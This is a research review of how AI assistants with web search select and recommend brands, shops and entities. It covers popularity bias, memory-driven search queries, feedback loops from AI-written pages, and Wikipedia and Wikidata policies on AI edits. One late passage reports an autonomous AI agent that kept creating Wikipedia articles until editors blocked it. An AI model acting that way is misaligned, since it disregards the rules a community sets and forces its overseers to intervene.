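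The researchers listed 533 brands from 19 sectors, from business software to consumer products, and sorted them into five tiers of prominence. They based the tiers on outside lists, such as analysts' rankings for the leaders, recent intakes of the startup programme Y Combinator for the specialists, and company registers for the regional firms. Where no list existed, a language model drafted one and people reviewed it.

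The researchers then put 215 buying questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with built-in web search. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort, which made four set-ups. For every brand in the question's sector, they recorded how far it got:

1. The brand appeared in neither the search nor the answer.
2. It appeared in the search but not in the answer.
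3. The answer mentioned it without recommending it.
4. The answer recommended it.

A mention or recommendation counted only if two language models, reading the answer separately, both identified it. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, except for the last column, which covers all runs and search tools. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Tier | Appears in the search | Recommended once it appears | Product | Never appears in any run |
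|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | 77% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 0% |
| Established challengers | 60% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 0% |
| Mid-market | 23% | 35.1% | 8.1% | 12% |
| Specialists | 8% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 48% |
| Regional companies | 3% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 52% |

By this estimate, the model recommends a category leader in about 31% of the answers where it could, and a regional company in about 0.4%. The estimate is rough because it multiplies two rates with different bases. The first rate counts only brands that appeared in the search, while the second also includes brands that the answer named without finding them there. The product therefore leaves out some recommendations from memory, which probably go mostly to famous brands. The regional estimate also rests on few cases, and the 95% interval for the second rate, the recommendation rate, is 9.5% to 17.1% for regional companies.

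Some of the gap may be justified, because the researchers counted a brand as relevant if it belonged to the question's sector, even if it served a different country. A French accounting firm is a poor recommendation for a British buyer, and regional companies appeared much more often when the question named their home region. The specialist tier also included many recent startups, so it mixes obscure companies with new ones.

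About half of the brands in the two lowest tiers never appeared in 37,000 runs, but this is less extreme than it sounds because the runs used only 215 questions across 19 sectors. A brand was therefore relevant to only about 11 questions on average, and different questions might have turned up some of the missing companies.

### Where smaller companies drop out

Specialist companies lose out mostly at the search stage. Across the four set-ups, the models recommended 25% to 36% of the specialists that appeared in the search results, about the same as the 25% to 41% for category leaders. Regional companies do worse in both search and recommendation.

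The search tool accounts for part of this. The researchers also gave the models two outside search tools, Exa, which searches by meaning, and Brave, which matches keywords. Of the specialists that appeared at all, 60% appeared only through Exa or Brave, compared with 14% of the category leaders. The companies found only this way had web pages that the built-in search did not return.

The 60% figure probably overstates the difference between tools. When the researchers repeated a question with the same model and tool, the two lists of recommended brands had an overlap of only 0.50 to 0.61 (the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one). Extra runs of the built-in search would probably have found some of the missing specialists.

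In 750 four-turn conversations, a language model played the buyer and GPT-5.4 mini answered. Follow-up questions added few new brands because the buyer mostly asked about ones that the first answer had already named.

Newer models may help a little. On 50 of the questions, GPT-5.5 named an average of 16.4 brands per answer, against 10.6 for GPT-5.4. The chance that an answer named a given regional company rose from 0.04% to 0.07%, while the chance for a category leader rose from 3.8% to 4.4%. These rates are apparently low because they count every brand on every question, whatever its sector. Smaller companies gained more in proportion, though Jack and colleagues describe the gain as fading towards the bottom tiers, which is true in percentage points. The researchers found no comparable gain between two generations of Anthropic's larger Opus models.

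### Popularity with search on and off

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested whether web search weakens the advantage of popular brands. They took 80 questions, none of which named a brand, from Italians' Google searches about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar each question with and without a short description of the buyer, and with web search on and off, ten times each, and collected 19,200 answers.

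They measured a brand's popularity by v, the average number of Google searches for its name each month in Italy, and fitted the line

mention rate = a + b × log₁₀(1 + v),

where the mention rate is the percentage of answers that name the brand. The slope b is the gain in percentage points from ten times as many searches. It was 0.87 with web search off and 0.89 with it on, a difference well within the margin of error. Popularity therefore counted as much when the models could search as when they relied on memory.

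Most brands rarely appeared, so a slope below one point is larger than it looks. The least popular fifth of brands appeared in under 1% of answers, and the most popular fifth in 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the model. With search on, brands in the top fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in their sector.

The slope does not cover companies that the models rarely or never mention, because the researchers included only brands that at least one model had mentioned five times or more. The comparison is also weaker for Gemini, which searched the web in only 44% of the answers where search was available.

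Describing the buyer's circumstances before the question reduced the advantage somewhat, from a slope of 0.98 for bare questions to between 0.80 and 0.89. Having to match a budget and a level of experience may make a model less likely to list the best-known names.

### How memory steers the search

A model with web search can find obscure companies that it doesn't know, but it decides what to search for. If a user asks for a cheap Mediterranean cruise without naming a company, GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it has read any web page, so any company in that query comes from the model's memory.

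Monaco and colleagues found that, among the travel brands GPT-5.5 went on to mention, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were already in its first query, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. They report a significant difference only in these two sectors.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found the same habit in a smaller model. They asked GPT-5.4 nano, without web search, which brands it would recommend for each of 651 questions about American home internet. When they then let it search, its queries included a brand in 67% of cases if it had named that brand from memory for the same question, and in 11% of cases otherwise.

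Suppose a search that includes a company's name finds a page about it 95% of the time, and a general search finds one 30% of the time. Both values are invented. With the rates from Chen and Koudas, the chance of finding a remembered company is

0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.74,

and the chance for a company the model did not recall is

0.11 × 0.95 + 0.89 × 0.30 = 0.37.

In this example, the search tool treats the two companies identically, but the agent finds the one it remembers twice as often. The pages it then reads will seem to support choosing that company, even though the agent made the choice before reading them.

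The brands a model names depend on its search queries as well as its memory. Monaco and colleagues found that when two answers to the same question came from more similar queries, they also named more similar sets of brands. With search on, 95.5% of the brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned appeared in at least one source that the search returned.

Chen and Koudas's findings seem to conflict with this. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT's model mentioned a brand that the question had not named, none of the cited pages mentioned that brand. But the model cited only about 3 of the 26 pages it retrieved per question, so some of those brands may have appeared on pages it retrieved but didn't cite. The two studies also used different models and markets.

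Small companies in a niche market depend much more on search. Chen and Koudas repeated their study with 55 questions about software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms write proposals. ChatGPT's model could name the vendors they tracked for 2% to 16% of the questions, and it included a brand in 3% of its queries, compared with 28% for home internet. It picked up vendor names from its first round of results. The odds that an answer named a vendor were about 40 times higher if it cited an independent page that named that vendor. For the large internet providers, the odds were about four times higher.

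Gemini's model named the same vendors far more often, for 60% to 96% of the questions, so a company's visibility can depend on which assistant someone uses.

### The same page under different names

A popular brand may also have a better product or web page. To separate the effect of the name from that of the content, Monaco and colleagues gave four models a question and five real product pages to rank. They changed only one page, the target, replacing the names of the brand and its products and keeping every other word. Web search was off. The experiment covered 24 questions and 38,400 rankings.

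The target's average position, where 1 is the top, was 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. Keeping the real brand but inventing the product name lowered it by 0.14 positions, so the brand name accounted for the remaining 0.30 of the 0.44 drop.

The models appear to rank a brand higher if they recognise its name, but not higher still if it is more famous. When the researchers put a different real brand on the page, the better-known brand ranked only 0.05 positions above the lesser-known one, a difference that could be due to chance. The lesser-known brand ranked 0.19 positions above an invented one.

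This is compatible with the strong effect of popularity in the audit. There, the models had to recall or find the brands themselves, and popular names are easier to recall. In the experiment, the page supplied the name. Popularity may therefore matter mainly for whether a brand is considered at all.

The experiment did not test companies unknown to the models, which have the most at stake. Every "lesser-known" brand in it had appeared in the models' own answers during the audit. A real but obscure company might do no better than an invented one. The researchers also rewrote the target page in three styles meant to appeal to AI systems, without changing any facts, but it gained only 0.02 positions, so better wording is unlikely to make up for an unknown name.

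Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found a much larger effect when only the name differed. They showed three models ten skincare products with the same price, rating, reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

The advantage shrank when an invented brand offered something better. The invented brand won 64% to 80% of the time with the smallest improvement the researchers tested in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. They estimate that a rating about 0.075 stars higher would be enough to win half the trials. Results varied widely between models. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 22% of the trials with Claude and 92% with GPT-4o mini.

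In a separate test, the brand explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, and price, rating and reviews explained 82.4%. Those shares depend on how far apart the researchers set the good and bad products, so they don't carry over to a real shop. The results are consistent with a model using a familiar name to choose between otherwise similar products. The real pages in the Milan experiment differed from each other in many ways, which may be why the name mattered less there.

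Recognition can also hurt a company. Chen and Koudas gave models descriptions of five products with the brand names hidden or shown. When the names were shown, the share of ChatGPT's answers that ranked Spectrum, a large American cable company, in the top three fell by 33 percentage points. The share rose by 12 points for Google Fiber and by 16 for Loopio, a small software vendor. Many of the questions were about fibre internet, and the model apparently treated a cable company as a poor match.

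### Famous brands that models leave out

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (September 2026), Malthouse, Lee and colleagues found little sign that models favour popular brands. They asked six models, with web search off, for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. They repeated each question 40 times per model, which gave 1,200 lists.

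Several household names never appeared in the models' recommendations, including L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills, and Braun and Philips for coffee makers. The researchers measured popularity with salience scores from the market research firm Kantar, and these were only weakly related to how prominently the models recommended a brand. Disney Cruise Line scored 111 and almost never appeared, while Viking scored 70 and was on every list. For drills and jackets, the models tended to recommend expensive brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx.

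The conflict with the Milan audit is smaller than it looks, because the two teams measured popularity differently. Monaco and colleagues used Google searches, while Malthouse and colleagues used salience. When Malthouse and colleagues compared recommendations with Google searches instead, the correlation was 0.63, and search interest was the best of their five predictors.

The search measure in the September study also combined the brand with the product, as in searches for a brand's hiking jackets. Someone can know L.L.Bean well without thinking of it for hiking jackets. The models' lists may reflect how often people connect a brand with that product, and general fame is a poor measure of that connection.

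Most of the brands in the September study were leading competitors, and five places can't hold them all. A study of leading brands can show which large companies models omit, but not how much worse small companies do.

The models could name the missing brands when given the right cue, much as a search tool can hold an entry that a vague query doesn't return. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 questions describing a buyer's needs for a drill and 20 for a jacket, without naming a brand. Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When the questions borrowed phrases from the companies' own marketing, Craftsman's share rose to 81.3% and L.L.Bean's to 88.5%.

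### Whether fame is a sign of quality

Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. Recommending them may suit the average buyer. Reviews show why a careful adviser with no bias towards fame might still prefer a well-known option.

Suppose the average café in a town has 4.3 stars. One café has 4.9 stars from 5 reviews, and another has 4.6 stars from 500. A common way to allow for small samples is to mix in some imaginary reviews at the town's average, here 50 of them:

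adjusted rating = (n × r + 50 × 4.3) / (n + 50),

where n is the number of reviews and r is the café's own rating. The little-known café gets 4.35 and the well-known one 4.57. The first may really be better, but the evidence for the second is stronger.

*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) found that AI assistants seem not to consider star ratings when they decide which places to include in their answers. The study compares a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali with 2,208 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all using web search. Norly, the company that funded and conducted the study, discloses a commercial interest in it.

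The assistants never recommended 85.6% of the places, or 72.6% of those with at least 50 Google ratings. Both shares would have been lower with more questions and more varied ones, since the 96 questions covered only eight types of customer and each answer recommended four or five places on average.

Pitenin then used odds ratios to see what the recommended places had in common. An odds ratio of 1 means that a feature makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the odds of a recommendation. The ratio was 1.92 for having a website, 1.54 for listing prices, and 1.64 for having more reviews by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation). For a higher star rating it was 0.89, which is not clearly different from 1. Among the recommended places, however, a higher rating slightly raised the odds of coming first.

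This pattern suggests that assistants find the places with the most material online, whether or not customers like them better. This is only an association, so a place that adds a website will not necessarily gain recommendations. But it weakens the argument that fame is just a proxy for quality, at least in determining which places get onto the list.

Some of the pages and memories the assistants used were also out of date. They recommended 14 permanently closed venues a total of 93 times, while only one name in more than 12,000 mentions was probably invented. Small businesses open and close often, so an assistant with old information can miss a new café and recommend the one it replaced.

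Neither the Milan audit nor Jack and colleagues' study checked recommendations against an independent measure of quality. Monaco and colleagues propose comparing recommendations with a full inventory of offers matched for price and specification. Until someone does that, nobody can tell how much of the preference for popular brands benefits buyers.

### When the agent does the buying

Assistants have begun to complete purchases. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay after the user confirms the order, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026). Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reports a 15-fold rise in AI shopping orders on the e-commerce platform Shopify. But the firm QAwerk found in tests that shops' checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents.

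Research on agents' purchases still relies mainly on mock shops and simulations. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a shop page with eight products in each category and had agents choose one and add it to the cart. Every product was visible on the page, so the test doesn't cover cases where an agent's search fails to find a product.

The agents still concentrated their choices on a few products. They never bought the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers, although Amazon is well known. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Replacing a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release shifted sales between products and moved the model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. These models date from 2025, but a seller today could also lose customers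 because of a model update without ever learning why.

Other simulations suggest that names and timing matter too. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) changed only the brand name of a Neutrogena product, to "Neutrovia", and its likes from simulated shoppers fell from 468 to 332. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), an earlier study, Magentic Marketplace, found that shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, and that responding quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as offering better quality. A small company with slow systems would be at a disadvantage even if the agent had found it.

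Limits on supply can help lesser-known companies. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which AI agents chose the carriers. The agents had the same preferences, so they crowded onto one carrier on the first day. Once it was full, the overflow gave work to new carriers with no ratings. Showing the agents more candidates, however, raised the average measure of concentration from 0.26 to 0.43, presumably because their favourite then appeared on more of the lists. Better search could therefore concentrate sales further if every agent prefers the same company.

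No published study seems to have tracked agents' real purchases to compare well-known sellers with obscure ones. Before ChatGPT Wallet pays, it shows the user the seller, items, total and card to confirm. This lets the user stop a wrong order, but it doesn't reveal suitable products that the agent never found.

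## Whether agents' own output deepens the gaps

Agents also affect the sources they search, which could make thin sources thinner. People publish web pages that assistants drafted, software can write facts into databases such as Wikidata, and a reader who gets an answer from an assistant may never open the Wikipedia article behind it. Researchers have counted the AI-written pages that assistants cite and the readers that Wikipedia has lost. But only simulations have shown an assistant's answers narrowing as it reads its own pages, and nobody seems to have counted the facts that AI tools add to Wikidata.

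### Answers that become sources

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens when people publish an assistant's answers and its search tool then finds them. Both work for Graphite, a marketing firm with a tool for tracking questions to AI assistants, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

They used 1,019 questions of two kinds. Entity questions compare named things, such as restaurants in San Francisco, and editorial questions ask for advice, such as how to improve a personal brand. They left out questions with one correct answer, because those answers ought to be identical. Every simulation started from pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question in January 2026, then repeated three steps:

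1. The model answers the question ten times from the current pages.
2. It expands one or more of these answers into online articles without changing their content.
3. The articles replace some or all of the pages, or join them.

The table gives results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 entity questions and 57 editorial ones. An entity question had "collapsed" if all ten answers named exactly the same entities. An editorial question had collapsed if a language model judged every pair of answers it checked to be paraphrases.

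| Design | What changes each round | Rounds | Entity questions collapsed at the end | Editorial questions collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every page | 10 | 88.1% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | One new article replaces one original page | 20 | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | One new article joins a pool, and a search tool picks the ten best-matching extracts | 30 | 77.2% | 75.4% |

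Of the 1,528 simulations, which included runs with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.6% ended in collapse. About 8% already met the definition of collapse in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles, so the increase was slightly smaller than 79.6%. In a control without self-written articles, answers varied only as much as random sampling would produce.

One entity question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live-streaming site). At first, GPT-5.2 named Kai Cenat in all ten answers, xQc in half of them and Squeezie in two. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was now in all ten, and Ninja, who had often been named at first, no longer appeared.

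### Which names survive

When Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, different streamers remained each time. Entities named in few of the first answers dropped out most often, but even those named in all ten disappeared 7% to 10% of the time. The video game *Half-Life* was on every list of the best games at first and later on none.

In a simplified model, this can happen without any preference for famous names. Suppose a share p of the answers name an entity. An article based on one randomly chosen answer then names it with probability p. If later answers only copied their sources, the share would drift at random until it reached 0 or 1, where it would stay. The entity would end up in every answer with probability p and in none with probability 1 − p. Squeezie, who started at 0.2, would have an 80% chance of disappearing from the answers and a 20% chance of appearing in all of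 them.

Squeezie would lose nothing on average over many runs, but the real web has only one run. If an assistant names Kapanadze in one of ten lists of Tbilisi botanists, Kapanadze's chance of a lasting place in this model is also one in ten. A botanist the assistant never names has no chance, because copying cannot add a name. The process therefore makes existing omissions harder to undo.

The simulations were less neutral than this model. The answers named most entities more often than their sources did, and this effect levelled off once about five of the ten pages mentioned an entity. A name on several pages therefore has an advantage over a name on only one. Questions whose first answers named more entities were less likely to collapse (a correlation of −0.34).

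### Whether assistants find their own pages

Two of the three designs gave the new article directly to the model. In the Search design, the article had to compete with other pages, but only in a small pool that nobody else added to. If a question began with ten pages, about three-quarters of its pool would have been the model's own writing by round 30. On the real web, other people keep publishing, and a search engine may rank a new article on an unknown site low. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they have not shown such a collapse outside their simulations.

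The researchers' results also narrow the conditions under which this happens. In the second round of Replace One, the model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for AI-written pages among the originals and 7.4% for human-written ones. Among pages that a language model had rated equally highly for organisation, relevance and directness, the model still cited its own articles almost three times as often as the others. AI authorship alone made no detectable difference. About 40% of the original pages were AI-written, yet only 3% of the entity questions had collapsed at the start.

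The effect probably occurs only when an article restates what the same model would answer to nearly the same question. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model favoured the article's content or its style. Most AI-written pages do not restate a model's answer this closely, but some marketing does. A company could ask ChatGPT for the best payroll software and publish the reply as a blog post, feeding the list back to ChatGPT.

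Assistants cite many AI-written pages, although estimates differ widely. Using the detector GPTZero, Druck and Smith classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's cited pages as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then checked 19,154 cited pages with a different detector, Pangram. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and only 7.3% for ChatGPT.

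The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference for ChatGPT. Questions about the best products often lead to marketing pages, while questions about health and politics lead more often to government sites. In June, 45.8% of the pages cited for Druck and Smith's entity questions were AI-written, compared with 27.5% for their editorial questions. Druck and Smith also counted pages that mixed human and AI writing. The two detectors performed similarly when Allaham and Diakopoulos tried them on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero 30%, so both estimates may be too low.

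Neither count measures how many of the cited pages came from earlier answers by the same assistant, which is the number that matters most for collapse.

### How search ranks AI-written text

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the South Korean search company Naver tested whether AI-written pages crowd out others in search results. They collected ten pages through Google for each of 1,000 search queries with known answers. GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 more pages per query, each merging a random selection of the originals into an article meant to rank well. The researchers added these one at a time and ranked the growing pool with BM25 or a language model.

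| AI-written share of the pool | Share of the top ten, BM25 | Share of the top ten, language model | Accuracy of answers, BM25 | Accuracy of answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

In the last row, a ranking that ignored who wrote each page would have put 67% AI-written pages in the top ten, so they were overrepresented by 13 or 14 points. Part of that excess was justified, because 66.8% of the AI-written pages were correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages.

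Yu and colleagues conclude that the diversity of sources collapsed while accuracy stayed steady, but they measured who wrote the pages and not how many different facts or entities the pages covered. The merged articles could hardly add anything the ten originals lacked, and in the last row they left only two places in the top ten for original pages. If only one original named Kapanadze, it could easily drop out of the top ten, and the name would then survive only if a merged article had kept it. Measuring accuracy on ordinary queries would not reveal the loss.

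In a second test, GPT-5-nano wrote pages without using the originals and deliberately changed names and numbers. When such pages made up two-thirds of the pool, they took 19% of the top-ten places in BM25's rankings. The language model kept nearly all of them out of the top ten, but running one on every search is expensive.

Dense retrievers can rank AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* traces this bias to training. The researchers mixed human-written passages with versions reworded by Meta's Llama 2, then scored how well each retriever ranked the relevant passages of each kind. They measured bias as the human score minus the AI score, as a percentage of the two scores' average, so a negative number means the retriever favored AI text.

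Before its final training stage, Contriever ranked human text above AI text, scoring +19.9 on a set of scientific claims and +17.7 on a set of ordinary questions. After training on MS MARCO, the collection of queries and passages developers most often use for this stage, it ranked AI text higher, scoring −25.5 and −22.6. Other retrievers were mixed before this training, and all ranked AI text higher after it.

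An earlier explanation was that retrievers rank predictable wording higher, and language models tend to produce such wording. When the researchers tested this, predictability matched the retrievers' choices barely better than chance. A developer could therefore probably reduce the preference by choosing different training data. Until then, a plainly written herbarium history could rank below a polished AI rewrite of the same text. Searchers could still find Kapanadze if the rewrite kept the name, but the herbarium's page would also compete with AI-written pages about other botanists.

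The effect of weak human checking appears in a mathematical model by Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*. It follows competing answers to a new question as people post them, search engines index them and AI systems repeat them back onto the web. At each step, an answer c of quality q(c) passes with probability

(q(c) + C) / sum over all answers i of (q(i) + C),

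where the qualities add up to 1 and C measures how poorly the step tells good answers from bad. Take three answers with qualities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With C = 0, the worst passes 20% of the time. With C = 1, it passes 30% of the time and the best only 37.5%.

Garetto and colleagues conclude that false answers can spread if people adopt AI faster than they can check its answers. Their data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange support only the claim that good answers take time to appear, and the feedback loop remains theoretical. The model best fits subjects with nothing yet online, where the first answer has little competition.

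### Writing proposed facts into a shared graph

When a model supplies a missing fact for a single question, a mistake normally affects only that answer. If software writes the fact into a shared knowledge graph, every later agent can retrieve the mistake.

*OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fill gaps from the graph's own contents. It groups entities that share a fact, such as the occupation "botanist", and proposes that any other fact about one member might also be true of the rest. If Lomidze worked at a university, it proposes that Kapanadze did too. The same kind of prediction model as in Explore-over-Graph discards unlikely proposals, and a language model judges the rest.

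The researchers tested this by removing a random 20% of the facts from several graphs. The table shows how many of the removed facts the method could still recover at each stage.

| Graph | Every entity and relation in the fact still in the graph | Proposed | Left after the first filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of Wikidata facts | 96.0% | 70.7% | 41.9% |
| Sample of Freebase facts | 96.1% | 49.1% | 32.4% |
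| Graph that a language model built from economic and policy documents | 55.8% | 9.6% | 4.9% |

The second column shows a limit that more searching cannot overcome. Removing facts made some entities disappear completely. This method only combines the entities and relations that remain, so, like Explore-over-Graph, it cannot create new entries. Other completion methods can add new entities, usually by taking them from text.

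The method also did worse where entries were thin. The third graph has fewer than two facts per entity and more than 17,000 kinds of relation, so few entities share anything. When the researchers kept only entities and relations that appeared at least three times, the share of removed facts that the method proposed rose to 30%. Well-documented entities belong to more groups and so get more proposals. If editors accepted every proposal, detailed entries would probably grow faster than thin ones, although Ieng and colleagues did not compare the two within one graph.

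Accuracy is also a problem at full scale. The best version of the language model's check had an F1 of 0.91 on the Wikidata sample, but half the proposals in that test were true. In the full set, the first filter left about 2.6 million proposals, of which only 5,024 were removed facts. If precision and recall in the test were both 0.91, the model wrongly accepted about 9% of false proposals. At that rate, it would accept roughly 235,000 false proposals and 4,600 removed facts, or about 50 to one. The real ratio would be better because some proposals counted as false are true facts that the sample never held, but a person would still have to review the accepted proposals.

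A claim can also follow from its source and be wrong. The researchers' example of a missing fact is that chloroquine treats the virus that causes COVID-19, which their source text supports because American regulators had approved emergency use. The regulators withdrew that approval in June 2020 after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. If such a claim were added to a graph without a date or a source, it would look like any other fact.

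### AI edits to Wikidata

The official Wikidata server for AI models only reads data, but other software can also write it. De Dauw's *Use Wikidata and Wikibase with AI* describes a free server that lets an assistant create items and add statements on Wikidata or any site that uses the same software. De Dauw works with a company that sells services for such sites, and credits Anthropic's Claude with writing the page.

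In the demonstration, an assistant copied the entries for ten Belgian libraries from Wikidata into another database and created the town entries they needed. Such tools can therefore add missing entities, which *OMNIA* cannot do. De Dauw warns that an assistant can choose the wrong property or duplicate an existing item. Duplicates are a particular risk for people like Kapanadze, because an agent that searched only for the Latin spelling might miss the Georgian entry, create a second one and split the facts between them.

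The demonstration did not write to Wikidata because Wikidata's bot policy covers batch edits. According to *Data Work in Memory Institutions* (2025), people who run bots must seek the community's approval. These rules apply to automated edits in general, and Wikidata seems to have no separate rule for edits that a language model proposes. Edits made with De Dauw's server name the tool in their summaries, so someone could count them, but a fact that a person copies from a chatbot has no such label.

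Around the start of 2026, Wikidata asked for comments on reforming its inclusion rules, which date from 2013. Looser rules would admit more people like Kapanadze, but would also make it easier for AI tools to add entries in bulk.

Automation created a loop between Wikipedia and Wikidata before language models. Farda-Sarbas found that Wikidata's bots often import from Wikipedia, which makes their sources less diverse. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of automated writing for Wikipedia, describes systems that generate summaries or whole articles from Wikidata. An error can therefore pass from one to the other and back. An agent that found the same employer for Kapanadze in both might take the match as confirmation, even though both had copied a single entry.

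### Fewer readers, perhaps fewer editors

Wikipedia is losing readers, and some of them are probably moving to AI. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that human page views fell by 8% in a year, according to Wikimedia Foundation figures from October 2025. The Foundation had first improved its bot detection after some traffic that looked human turned out to be automated. It blames the fall on AI search and social media.

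The Signpost cites figures from the web analytics firm Similarweb showing that monthly visits fell 23% between 2022 and 2025, a drop of more than 1.1 billion. The writer doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and suspects that undetected bots make the remaining audience look larger than it is.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) provides stronger evidence on cause. It compares visits from search engines to Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in other languages, to separate the effect of Google's AI Overviews from other changes. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that the estimated effect is a fall of about 5% in visits from search, and that Google disputes the measure. Even if every reader came from a search engine, a 5% fall would explain only about a fifth of a 23% drop. The estimate does not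 include people who ask a chatbot instead of searching.

The Foundation worries that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. This is plausible, because people who edit Wikipedia usually start as readers, but there is little evidence for it so far. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of an AI tool on Korean Wikipedia, reports that earlier research found mixed effects on readership and little effect on editing. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* cites a study of the period after ChatGPT's launch that found weaker evidence of reduced editing than of lost views. The articles that lost the most readers in that study were recent, popular and similar to ChatGPT's answers, so the losses were not concentrated in obscure subjects.

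Wikidata may depend less on readers than Wikipedia does, because bots make most of its edits. Bots make only about 15% of contributions to Wikipedia, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026). But a decline in Wikipedia editing would still affect Wikidata, because fewer new articles would give bots less to import and leave more items without vectors.

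Losing a few editors would matter most in a small language edition, where a handful of people may write most of the articles. Published figures mainly cover English Wikipedia or all editions together. Separate traffic and editing figures for small editions, such as the Georgian one, seem to be missing, so nobody can yet say whether AI is harming them more or less than the large ones.

### Editing drives that use AI

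AI can also help fill gaps, and the Open Knowledge Association (OKA) tried to do this on a large scale. The non-profit paid editors from the Global South a little under $400 each and encouraged them to translate articles into English with chatbots, according to Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation*. Translation gives English readers, and agents that search in English, access to articles about people and places that other editions already cover. People like Lomidze, who has only a Georgian article, could benefit.

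404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes invented material in the translations. OKA had told its translators to check the chatbots' suggestions and to change content only after confirming that the change was correct, but Wikipedia's editors still found errors. The reports do not give the number of entities English Wikipedia gained or the share of translations with mistakes, so it is unclear whether the project did more good than harm.

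Wiki Education runs programmes that teach people to edit Wikipedia. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles from these programmes, or about 6%, as AI-written. Wiki Education proposed deleting some of them because they contained so much invented content, though other editors objected in several cases. In the first half of 2026, it ran participants' edits through Pangram and automatically emailed those whose text was flagged. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) still describes verifiability as a central concern.

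Editors have responded with stricter rules. In March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, English Wikipedia banned text generated by language models from new and existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing. In February, German Wikipedia's editors voted 208 to 108 for a complete ban on text that language models generate or edit, according to Wikimedia Deutschland.

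The rules also cover autonomous agents. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes one that wrote articles until editors blocked it. Its subjects included Long Bets, a site for public wagers, and two ideas from AI safety research, constitutional AI and scalable oversight. A language model can already answer questions about these subjects, and they were hardly the gaps that most need filling, though one agent's choices are weak evidence of what other agents would choose.

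Bans on AI-written articles protect accuracy but somewhat reduce coverage. A short AI-written article about Kapanadze, in any language, would make the Wikidata entry eligible for a vector and easier to find, but the model would have few sources to draw on and no existing article to translate. Wikimedia Deutschland notes that generative AI does not "discover objects buried in archives", and an archive may hold the only record of where Kapanadze worked.
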